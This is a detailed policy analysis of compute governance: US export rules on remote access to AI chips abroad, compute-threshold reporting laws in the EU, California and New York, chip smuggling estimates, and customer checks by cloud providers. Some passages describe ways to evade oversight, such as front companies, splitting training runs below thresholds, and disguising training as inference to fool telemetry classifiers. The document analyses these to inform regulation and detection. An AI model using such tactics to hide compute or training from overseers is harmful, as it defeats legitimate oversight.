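Operators have a commercial reason to investigate subleases, since an operator that can't identify the people using its chips may have trouble buying more of them. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring its consent to every sublease and asking for records showing who owns the subtenant. Legitimate subtenants will then have to give up some privacy and wait longer for access.

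The presumption addresses operators that withhold information, but an operator could still falsify its tenant list, much as Super Micro's Thai customer allegedly helped to falsify end-user records. A supplier that had collected plausible documents might have no reason to doubt them. However, suppliers must keep records of these checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so investigators could later compare those records with the operator's bank payments and server logs.

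### Ninety days for existing tenants

Data center operators that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. Counting from November 19, 2026, the period ends on February 17, 2027. BIS warns that those who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions".

WilmerHale identifies two gaps in this provision. BIS does not define "significant" here, although the term probably refers to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. BIS also does not say which prohibition an operator would break by serving an existing tenant on chips it already owns. If nothing has moved and the use has not changed, it is hard to identify a transfer for BIS to license. The warning about future exports could still work, since an operator that can't buy new chips will gradually lose its business.

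An operator must also obtain the license within the 90 days, not merely apply for it. If BIS takes longer than that, the operator will have to choose between disconnecting a paying customer and risking its future supply.

### Licenses for five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The second part of the rule covers chips that might leave the data center. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer's intended use, and transfers within those countries also require one. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

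No license is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Instead, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports with detailed information about the products. BIS had no such record when most sales in the five countries needed no license. The reports cover the chips that American companies receive there, but not who rents them afterward.

The exemption doesn't cover the main license requirement. An American cloud company can import 10,000 chips into Malaysia without a license, but it needs one if it knows that more than 12,000,000 TPP will go to Chinese customers. A Malaysian-owned company needs a license for the same import even if all its customers are Malaysian.

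BIS treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently from the five other countries, where the exemption depends on where the recipient's parent company has its headquarters. According to Holland & Knight, exports of advanced chips to the UAE require a license unless every party to the transaction is on a list of entities preapproved by the US government. A separate rule in July had given the UAE more favorable treatment under BIS's export regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

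The remote access rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own AI chips made abroad. Foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, depending on where its designer is based. BIS formally removed both the diffusion framework and the 2024 streamlined authorization for foreign data centers from its regulations.

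### Were the rentals already illegal?

In the most disputed part of the rule, BIS now argues that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China was never limited to chips delivered to that entity. In its view, the control also covered, from the start, chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly and chips in a data center where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than 50 percent of the total computing capacity. BIS advises companies that violated the control to report themselves.

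On this reading, the older control, unlike the new one, has no minimum size. The table shows how both controls would apply to four hypothetical data centers, each with a single Chinese tenant.

| H100s in the data center | H100s the tenant uses | New control (more than 12,000,000 TPP) | 2023 control as BIS reads it (more than half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No license needed | License needed |
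| 2,000 | 1,500 | License needed | License needed |
| 5,000 | 500 | No license needed | No license needed |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | License needed | No license needed |

The BIS position is defensible, and both it and the 2009 opinion can be correct. The opinion was about whether an operator exports something to its remote user, whereas the 2023 control is about the earlier export of the chips to the operator. If a Malaysian company imports 2,000 chips only because a Chinese company has agreed to rent them all, it seems natural to say that they are "for" the Chinese company.

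But BIS gave companies little reason to read the 2023 control this way. It had told the cloud industry for years that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, and it didn't withdraw that advice when it introduced the control. Its guidance on the control, issued six months before the remote access rule, didn't mention remote users. The National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes the claims about earlier data centers as "contestable".

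The dispute could be expensive for operators that filled most of a data center with one Chinese tenant after November 2023. Reporting themselves would mean admitting to violations that a court might not recognize, but if they stay silent and BIS wins the argument, they may face penalties and lose access to new chips. The choice is easier for a large cloud company whose Chinese customers never used more than a small share of any one site.

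### Data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company that can no longer rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia may still be able to rent them in Virginia. The license requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The National Law Review explains that it therefore doesn't cover rentals of chips that stay in the United States.

Leaving out data centers in the United States is a large omission if the goal is to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models, since they can download a model from Virginia as easily as from Johor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the goal as preventing companies from evading restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The bureau has not explained why the same arrangement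 would be less dangerous on American soil.

The omission is easier to defend on legal and oversight grounds. BIS has authority over exports and would have to stretch that authority further to regulate a service that an American company provides from an American building. US investigators can also subpoena a domestic operator and search its premises, which they can't do in Malaysia. But these powers help only if the operator knows who its customers are and officials have a reason to ask. A general duty on US cloud companies to check their customers would address the problem more directly.

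### Costs for the host countries

The five countries bear much of the burden of a policy aimed mainly at China. Local operators must apply and wait for licenses, and their Chinese tenants may leave. American companies that build in the same places avoid the import license, which gives them an advantage when a developer needs capacity by a particular date. Industry and US partners had both protested against the diffusion framework before the Trump administration dropped it.

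BIS can reply that the new list is much shorter than a worldwide license requirement, and that the evidence of diversion through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand is strong. The US government can also investigate and punish an American parent company. These are good reasons to favor US companies if diversion is the concern. They are less persuasive when a Malaysian operator has run its servers honestly for years, because the rule has no general exemption for a good record and the operator still depends on BIS to grant its licenses quickly.

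BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia seems to be increasing its own oversight. Its trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two to find operators whose servers have never been switched on, which may mean the servers are somewhere else.

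The Chinese government already opposed US chip controls as a violation of market principles. It can also object that under the remote access rule, the United States now claims authority over a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one, even though the chips and both companies are outside US territory. The US government argues that the chips depend on US technology and remain subject to US law wherever they go. China has never accepted that principle, and Southeast Asian governments may also dislike it when their companies lose customers because of it.

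### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS has too few officers abroad to inspect every foreign data center. It therefore depends on suppliers to collect information and on operators to report it honestly, even though operators have the most to lose from disclosing a large Chinese tenant.

BIS can, however, make a strong threat to cut off a foreign operator's supply of new chips, since the operator needs them to stay competitive and can buy them from only a few companies. BIS can also write to a company to require a license for specified items going to a particular person or destination, without changing the general rule. A large operator that plans to keep growing will probably comply, but a small one with old servers and no plans to buy more has less reason to.

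Deliberate evasion would still be hard to detect. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in an unrestricted country whose owners are difficult to trace, or spread its work among several operators and stay below the threshold at each. But intermediaries take a share of the money, and training across separate sites is slow. The rule may therefore do more to prevent one very large Chinese training run abroad than many smaller ones.

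The rule also has a legal weakness. BIS adopted it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and WilmerHale doubts that this law authorizes all of it, especially if BIS tries to regulate the provision of computing capacity itself. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips and other controlled technology through cloud services. Opponents of the rule can ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power. BIS might answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt about powers an agency already has, and that the rule regulates the chips rather than the service.

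The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

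## Training-run laws and the facts regulators cannot check

Export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips. Separate laws require a developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of compute to report to the authorities, publish safety information, or both. The developer has the same duties whether it bought its chips from Nvidia, rented them in Johor or subleased them from a failed start-up, but its figures are much harder for officials to check in some of these cases than in others.

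### What developers have to report

The table covers the three main laws and, for comparison, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In the two state laws, a "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue.

| Law | Compute threshold | What the developer must report | When | In force |
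|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | A notice to the European Commission with the estimated training compute and the method used | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it | Since August 2, 2025; models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and serious safety incidents. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; summaries normally every three months | Since January 1, 2026 |
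| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California. Large developers also file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; the statement is due by January 1, 2027 and at least every two years after that | From January 1, 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; separate threshold for clusters | Large training runs, with security and risk practices; location and capacity of very large clusters | During and after planning of a run or purchase of a cluster | October 2023 to January 2025 |

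The EU law covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into a "systemic risk" category, and its provider must carry out extra safety assessments and reduce the risks. The two-week notification period can begin before training does. Developers allocate chips to large runs well in advance, so they can often tell during planning that a model will pass the threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The provider can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

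California's duties mostly begin later. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it releases the model, but it has no general duty to tell the state that training has started. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the state may learn of a model before its release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

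New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same safety frameworks and model reports as California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and it opened an online registration portal in November. Illinois has passed a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

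The training-run reports under Executive Order 14110 had the same main threshold that California and New York later chose (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). The order also required reports on hardware, so a company had to disclose a very large cluster even if it never trained a model there itself. None of the three current laws has an equivalent requirement.

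### The developer does the arithmetic

A developer must determine for itself whether it has passed the threshold. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises companies to write an internal memorandum recording their "computing assumptions" and explaining whether the law covers them. A company that concludes it is below 10^26 operations files nothing, and the state has no routine way to learn that the memorandum exists.

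Even a company that reports need not give California or New York a compute figure. The model report has to include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. An official could read the report without learning how many chips the developer used or who supplied them.

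In its disclosure statement, New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, which would help an investigator recognize a subsidiary or front company. The statement does not have to list chips, data centers or training runs. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorizes the new office to require further information, so the office might be able to ask for these without a new law.

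The EU asks for the most relevant information. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a notice must include the provider's compute estimate and the method used to produce it. If the provider used the hardware method, the Commission can ask how many chips it counted and compare the number with invoices. The Commission can also classify an unreported model as a systemic risk if it becomes aware of the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A 2026 regulation on fines, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms that the Commission can investigate a provider before opening formal proceedings. These powers are substantial, but the Commission has to suspect something before it can use them.

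The state laws also have a gap for companies with little revenue. Both impose their main penalties (up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York) only on large developers. Renting enough H100 time for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost roughly $207 million at the late November price. A start-up could pay for that with investors' money while earning far less than the $500 million a year threshold for large developers. It would still have to publish a model report and report serious incidents, but it would not face those penalties if it failed to. Officials are also least likely to know already about a new company that rents its chips.

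Employees could expose a false figure. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report certain dangers or violations, but these protections cover only staff responsible for critical safety risks. The engineer who knows how many chips a run used may work in a different department, though California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer. Brokers and data center operators are not the developer's employees, and SB 53 does not require them to report anything.

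California's legislators seem to have recognized the problem. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". That will be difficult if the definition still depends on training compute, because outsiders would need hardware information that the law does not require anyone to report.

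### Five facts behind a declaration

Suppose a developer tells an official it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, using 26,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. The arithmetic is correct, and the reported figure is below the American threshold. But the developer also rented 9,000 H100s from another company for 90 days to train the same model further by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. This added about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both state laws count this later training, so the true total is roughly 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

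The official can discover the omission only by looking beyond the developer's own statement. To test it properly, the official needs to know five things about the chips:

- **Where they are.** The location determines who can inspect them and which power company can confirm that they were running.
- **Who owns them.** The owner should have the invoice and serial numbers, which help to establish how many chips there are.
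- **Who operates them.** The operator has the electricity and network records and can disconnect a user.
- **Who uses them.** Officials have to identify the end user before they can add up its chips at different suppliers.
- **What they are used for.** Chips count toward a threshold only while they train the model in question, and the total also depends on how long and how efficiently they do so.

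No single company has to supply all five. In the example, the operator of the 9,000 chips could accurately report the owner, the location and the customer, but might believe the customer was using them to answer users' questions. The developer's logs would show whether that was true, but the official would have to know to ask for them.

### What each channel hides

The matrix shows whether an official could establish each fact from ordinary business and government records, without a criminal investigation. It separates sales of used servers from subleases because a sublease leaves the hardware in place.

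| Fact | Used server sale | Sublease | Diversion to China | Overseas rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Lost if the buyer moves them. The manufacturer knows the original destination | Known. They stay in the operator's building | Lost. Papers give a false destination or one stop on the route | Known. They are at the declared data center |
| Who owns them | Partly known. Private bills of sale may lead to the new owner | Known | Lost. Papers name an intermediary or front company | Known, though the owner's own parent may be unclear |
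| Who operates them | Lost until someone finds the new owner | Known | Lost | Known |
| Who uses them | Lost | Partly known. The operator may know only the original customer | Lost, unless the buyer publishes its purchase | Partly known. The operator knows its tenant, but perhaps not the tenant's customers |
| What they are used for | Lost | Mostly lost. The operator can estimate a ceiling on training compute | Lost | Mostly lost. The operator can estimate a ceiling on training compute |

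An official can recover most of the missing information about a sublease or an overseas rental by questioning the operator and its customer, if the country concerned cooperates. For large Chinese tenants abroad, BIS should now receive some of this information in license applications under the remote access rule. For a used server, an investigator has to trace each sale in turn. Diversion is even harder to investigate, because smugglers have replaced the true records with false ones and the companies that know the truth are mostly in China.

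An inspection can establish some of these facts, but only for a short time. Epoch AI cites a broker's account of a $120 million server order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Such a visit can establish where the servers are and who runs them that day. Because an appliance company is not an obvious user of 2,400 H100s, it also matters who will use them a month later, and the visit reveals little about that.

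The bottom row would be much the same for an ordinary cloud contract, so training-run laws would depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose even without the informal market. The informal market makes this worse because officials may no longer know which company to ask.

These losses can also build up with each resale. If a dealer sells a used server to a smuggler, who sells it to a data center in China, which then rents it to a developer, each transaction may be clear to the two parties involved. But an official who starts from the manufacturer's records will be able to trace the server only as far as the dealer.

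### From a stock of chips to a number of runs

Smuggled compute is harder to measure than estimates can make it seem. Epoch AI's median estimate, based on alleged cases and reports of sellers, is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100s, so the smuggled chips could support about twenty such runs at once if their owners gathered them into large clusters and used them only for training. Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 would be enough for about nine runs, and its high estimate of 1.6 million for about 49.

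These are maximum figures. A more general formula includes two further quantities:

runs at once = total H100e × share in large enough clusters × share of those used for training ÷ H100e per run

The table applies it to the same 660,000 H100e under different assumptions. The shares are illustrative because nobody outside these companies knows the true ones.

| How the owners use the chips | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
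|---|---|
| All in clusters of 32,500, all for training | About 20 |
| All for a single training run | 1, of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Half in large clusters, half of those for training | About 5 |
| All in separate clusters of 1,000 | None |
| All answering users' requests | None |

The same number of chips could support anywhere from zero to about twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP, depending on how the chips are divided among developers. A developer with 1,000 H100s would need about eight years for a run of that size, however many similar clusters other companies had. It could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in less than ten months, though, so developers with small clusters could still train many models above the EU threshold.

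The evidence on smuggling does not show which row is closest to the truth. Universities and other buyers of small lots are unlikely to have built frontier clusters. But chips from purchases as large as those by Super Micro's Thai customer or Megaspeed could have gone to one or two large developers, or intermediaries could have split them among hundreds of customers.

Training also competes with other uses for chips. A company with a popular chatbot needs chips to run it all day, and its researchers need some for experiments that never become a finished model. A university might use its chips for physics simulations.

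Epoch AI's conversion to H100e adds a smaller uncertainty. It compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Using TPP instead would lower the total slightly. Neither measure includes the speed of the links between chips.

Even if officials knew how many runs the smuggled chips had completed, they would still not know how many of those runs broke these laws. An undeclared run is a violation only if the developer had a duty to declare it. A Chinese company that trains a model in Shenzhen and offers it only in China, for example, does not have to notify Brussels. Investigators can estimate from the stock of chips how much training is possible, but to count violations they would also have to know who trained each model, how much compute they used and where they released it.

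### How much the gap matters

The gap is probably modest for the largest training runs. A 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days needs a cluster that draws about 40 megawatts before cooling. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that frontier-scale data centers are too large and use too much power to hide. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model also usually want customers and investors to hear about it. Epoch AI cannot demand xAI's records, but it still identified Grok-3 as probably the first model above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with a list of the big developers could ask each one about its current runs and would probably miss few of the very largest.

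Knowing more about smuggled chips would often not help regulators enforce these laws. The RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The EU can regulate a Chinese developer only if it offers its model in the European market. If an investigator found 32,500 smuggled H100s in a Shenzhen warehouse and identified their user, that user might have no duty to report anything to a Western government. The United States would have good reason to care about the discovery, but mainly because of its export controls and its intelligence agencies' interest in Chinese AI.

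The gap is more serious at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs about 3,250 H100s, which draw roughly 4 megawatts before cooling and could fit in a small part of an ordinary data center. A developer can get that many chips through sublets and marketplace purchases. It may be little known to officials, and it can release its model without saying how much compute it used. Outside estimates are too rough to settle a close case. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, would leave the Commission unsure whether the model was above the threshold.

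A regulator also needs to know about companies that have reported nothing. An honest notice from OpenAI doesn't show whether a new competitor has trained a model of the same size. If officials had reliable records of large chip users, they could check them against the notices received and question any user who had not filed one. Without such records, they depend on tips, public announcements and the developer's willingness to come forward. Such records matter most when a developer plans to keep a powerful model for internal use, since there may be no release to attract attention.

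Bringing back cluster reports would help officials make that comparison, especially for the largest sites. But Rahman finds that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites, which weakens any rule that applies only to clusters above a certain size.

The modest view is more convincing for companies that already train frontier models in the United States, because they have known sites, many employees and a lot to lose. It is less convincing for newer developers that rent their chips through intermediaries, and for runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The training-run laws would often not apply to smuggled chips in China, which account for the most dramatic numbers in this debate. Subleases and rentals by companies that sell models in Europe or the United States are a more direct problem for these laws, even though much of this trade is lawful.

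### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Some critics would reply that officials should worry less about measuring training compute, because better algorithms make it a poorer guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers, but their design made much better use of both. If progress halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that required 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would require only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2027, putting it below the American threshold even though it would be just as dangerous.

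A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Of the 30 or so models that Epoch AI expected to pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, some will be well behind the best. A law meant for a few unusual systems may then impose the same duties on companies with fairly ordinary ones, yet miss a smaller specialized model with a dangerous ability.

This is a strong objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but a weaker one to using a threshold only to decide which developers officials should examine first. A developer can calculate how much compute it will use before training, when there is no model to test yet. After training, regulators can use other evidence. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on capability tests, its number of users or its access to tools. California's legislators also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose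 significant risks in future and require further laws.

Governments can respond by lowering their thresholds, testing models directly, or both. If the threshold were lowered to 10^24 FLOP, a 90-day run could reach it with only about 325 H100s, or 41 ordinary servers. Far more companies have clusters of that size, and a broker could find a customer one in an existing data center. Officials would have to track many more subleases and small rentals, and most of the people they checked would be doing harmless work.

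Direct tests of a model's abilities avoid some of this burden, since an evaluator can run them without knowing which chips the developer used. But the evaluator has to know that the model exists and get access to it. For a public model, an account may be enough. If a developer trains a model on rented chips and keeps it private, officials may first hear of it from the company that rented out the chips.

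## Customer checks and usage reports by cloud providers

Know-your-customer (KYC) proposals would require companies that rent out chips to find out more about their largest customers and share some of what they learn with the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out a version for the United States, based on the rules that require banks to identify their clients. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what data cloud providers already have and how they could use it to check on developers.

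### One customer, from application to report

Egan and Heim proposed applying full checks only to customers whose total computing passes a threshold. They suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, which they estimated cost $50 million to train, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of models. Government and industry would revise the threshold regularly as algorithms improved.

Suppose the threshold for a full customer check is 10^25 FLOP, and an AI company asks a US cloud provider for 4,096 H100s for 60 days. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 8.4 × 10^24 operations, so the order doesn't require a full check. The provider still keeps a running total of the customer's operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach on days 36 and 58.

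On day 58 the company asks to keep the chips for another 60 days. It would pass the threshold on day 72, so the provider has two weeks to complete the check. The company provides proof of incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors. For each beneficial owner, it gives a date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The provider compares these details with official registries, asks what the chips are for and looks into any sublease. If the provider hasn't finished the check by day 72, it cuts off access.

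The provider also checks the company against a government profile of high-risk customers. Warning signs include an owner on a US restricted list, funding from an unclear source, large data flows to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than developers use for the best current models. If the company matches the profile, the provider reports it to the government, which can order the provider to pause or end the service. Otherwise, the provider keeps the records in case investigators need them.

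Heim and colleagues would give providers a larger role. A provider could refuse to run a large training job until the developer proved it had notified the authorities. It could also compare its own usage data with the developer's report and alert officials if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Officials would then have some independent evidence for checking figures that developers now calculate themselves.

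Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That is less certain now that a customer can rent enough H100 time to perform 10^25 FLOP for about $21 million and can add chips in small lots through marketplaces. Developers also spend compute on experiments, and Egan and Heim note that the total can be two to four times what the final model takes. A customer that has just reached 10^25 FLOP may therefore have trained no model with more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

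### What a provider can see without reading the customer's data

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. The table summarizes what they found.

| Data | What it can show | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names, payment method and internet addresses | Who opened the account and roughly where its users log in | Give false details or use a front company |
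| Billing records: type of chip, number of chips, hours | A ceiling on training compute | Very hard to falsify, but the customer can split its work between providers |
| Cluster data: power use and traffic between servers | Which servers are working together, and whether the pattern resembles training | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
| Server and chip data: how busy the processors and memory are | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Change how the job runs, probably making it slower |
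| Code, training data and the model | What the customer is doing | Providers don't normally inspect these |

A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A chatbot's servers constantly receive questions and send back answers, and their load usually varies with the time of day. The providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of information to find faults and improve their service.

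Even a measurement of how busy the chips were gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because some of the operations will have gone into failed runs or unrelated jobs.

A customer could prove more than this without showing anyone its code. Nvidia's H100 and some other processors can run software in a protected area that the provider cannot read. In principle, the customer could use this feature to produce a verifiable statement of how much compute a training run used. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that developers had yet to prove such methods in commercial use.

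### How well usage data separates training from other work

Accuracy has been high in published tests, but the conditions were easier than those a cloud company would face. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster, that told ten model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. That is a different task from separating training from other work. In most such research, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware.

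*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the test that comes closest to using what a cloud provider ordinarily sees. It used readings that Nvidia chips supply as standard, such as power and temperature, from 93 training workloads, 40 cases of inference (running a finished model) and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. Rahman and Tajdari had disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else.

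In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report that this classifier averaged 98.2 percent accuracy against types of disguise that were new to it. But it caught only 42.6 percent of the hardest cases. In these, the developer used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference.

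Gargiulo and Kulp measured electric current with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained only on the others, and three of the four were detected at least 99 percent of the time. The LoRA disguise was detected in 48 to 88 percent of cases, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule based on a short dip in power during each update.

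The weak result for LoRA matters less for rules about very large training runs, because a developer can't train a new frontier model by adjusting a small set of added parameters. A more serious limitation is that Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time producing answers, so the workload looks more like a chatbot's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines a whole data center's power use, but with computer-generated data, because real measurements weren't available. No one seems to have published a test on a cloud company's actual customers at frontier scale.

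If a provider reported every job its classifier flagged to a regulator, most of the reports could be false alarms even at a low error rate. Suppose a provider classifies 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs that a developer should have reported. If the classifier gets 3 percent of each kind wrong, it will flag about ten of those runs and 30 jobs that aren't. The provider should therefore first use billing records to exclude customers who have used too few chip-hours for a reportable run. It could then ask the rest what they are doing and use the classifier to decide whose answers to question further.

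The chip's own readings pass through software, and whoever runs that software could replace them with false ones. A provider checking a tenant who has full control of the servers should rely more on measurements from its own power and network equipment. A regulator who suspects the provider would need an independent probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's and access to the building.

### What US law requires so far

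In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect customers' addresses, phone numbers, means of payment and IP addresses, according to Mondaq's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024) adds that they would have had to identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

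The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's, since it had no minimum size and covered even free trials. One reason is that it was partly meant to carry out President Trump's January 2021 order against hackers. Heim and colleagues report criticism that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyber threats while harming privacy and US competitiveness.

BIS accepted comments until April 29, 2024, but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. Executive Order 14110, the basis for its reports on AI training, is no longer in force. US cloud companies still appear to have no general duty to identify customers who rent chips in their US data centers. The remote access rule doesn't create one, because it covers only data centers abroad.

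The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached know-your-customer conditions to the licensed chip sales to China that it began considering case by case in January 2026. Under the rule, the exporter must send BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks. The exporter must also list any remote users the buyer intends to serve who are in China or seven other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give military users or other prohibited parties remote access to the chips or to models trained on them. It also may not transfer the parameters of those models to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

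These conditions explicitly require information about the end user, which few other rules on chip sales do. But the exporter gets that information from the buyer, and US officials have little ability to inspect a data center in China. The conditions also don't require the buyer to report how much compute each user consumes. They are largely untested because very few of the licensed chips have arrived.

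BIS has suspended a third measure, the affiliates rule, through January 10, 2027. The rule, published in September 2025, automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) first suspended it until November 9, 2026. Days before that date, BIS extended the suspension without changing the rule's text, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce, in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports.

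While the 50% rule is suspended, BIS has to list subsidiaries by name, as it did with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix. If the rule returns, exporters will have to check who owns their customers as well as whether the customers themselves are listed. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it would cover a customer owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. Stakes of 30 and 15 percent would fall short, even if the two companies chose the customer's whole board. A test based on control, like the one in the 2024 proposal, would be better at catching that customer.

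### Extending the checks to brokers and subtenants

If a provider checks only the company that signed the contract, it learns nothing about a subtenant. The 2024 proposal partly dealt with this by making US providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) notes that resellers generally don't keep track of who their customers are. But BIS defined a foreign reseller as someone who had opened an account to supply the service to others, so a start-up that rented chips for its own model and sublet them later might not have counted as one.

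It would be safer to tie the duty to the transfer of access. Anyone who gives another company control of more than a certain number of chips would have to check that company and require it to do the same if it sublets them. This would cover cloud companies, start-ups with spare chips and brokers who rent out chips in their own name. A broker who only introduces the two sides could have a lighter duty, such as recording who they are.

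Customer checks also require someone to learn the end user's name. According to National Law Review, the remote access rule already covers access that a restricted company gets through an intermediary. But a start-up or broker may not want to name its customer to an operator that could deal with that customer directly next time. The end user could instead register with a government office and receive a reference number. The operator would open access only after confirming the number, and would learn the name only if the law or the contract required it.

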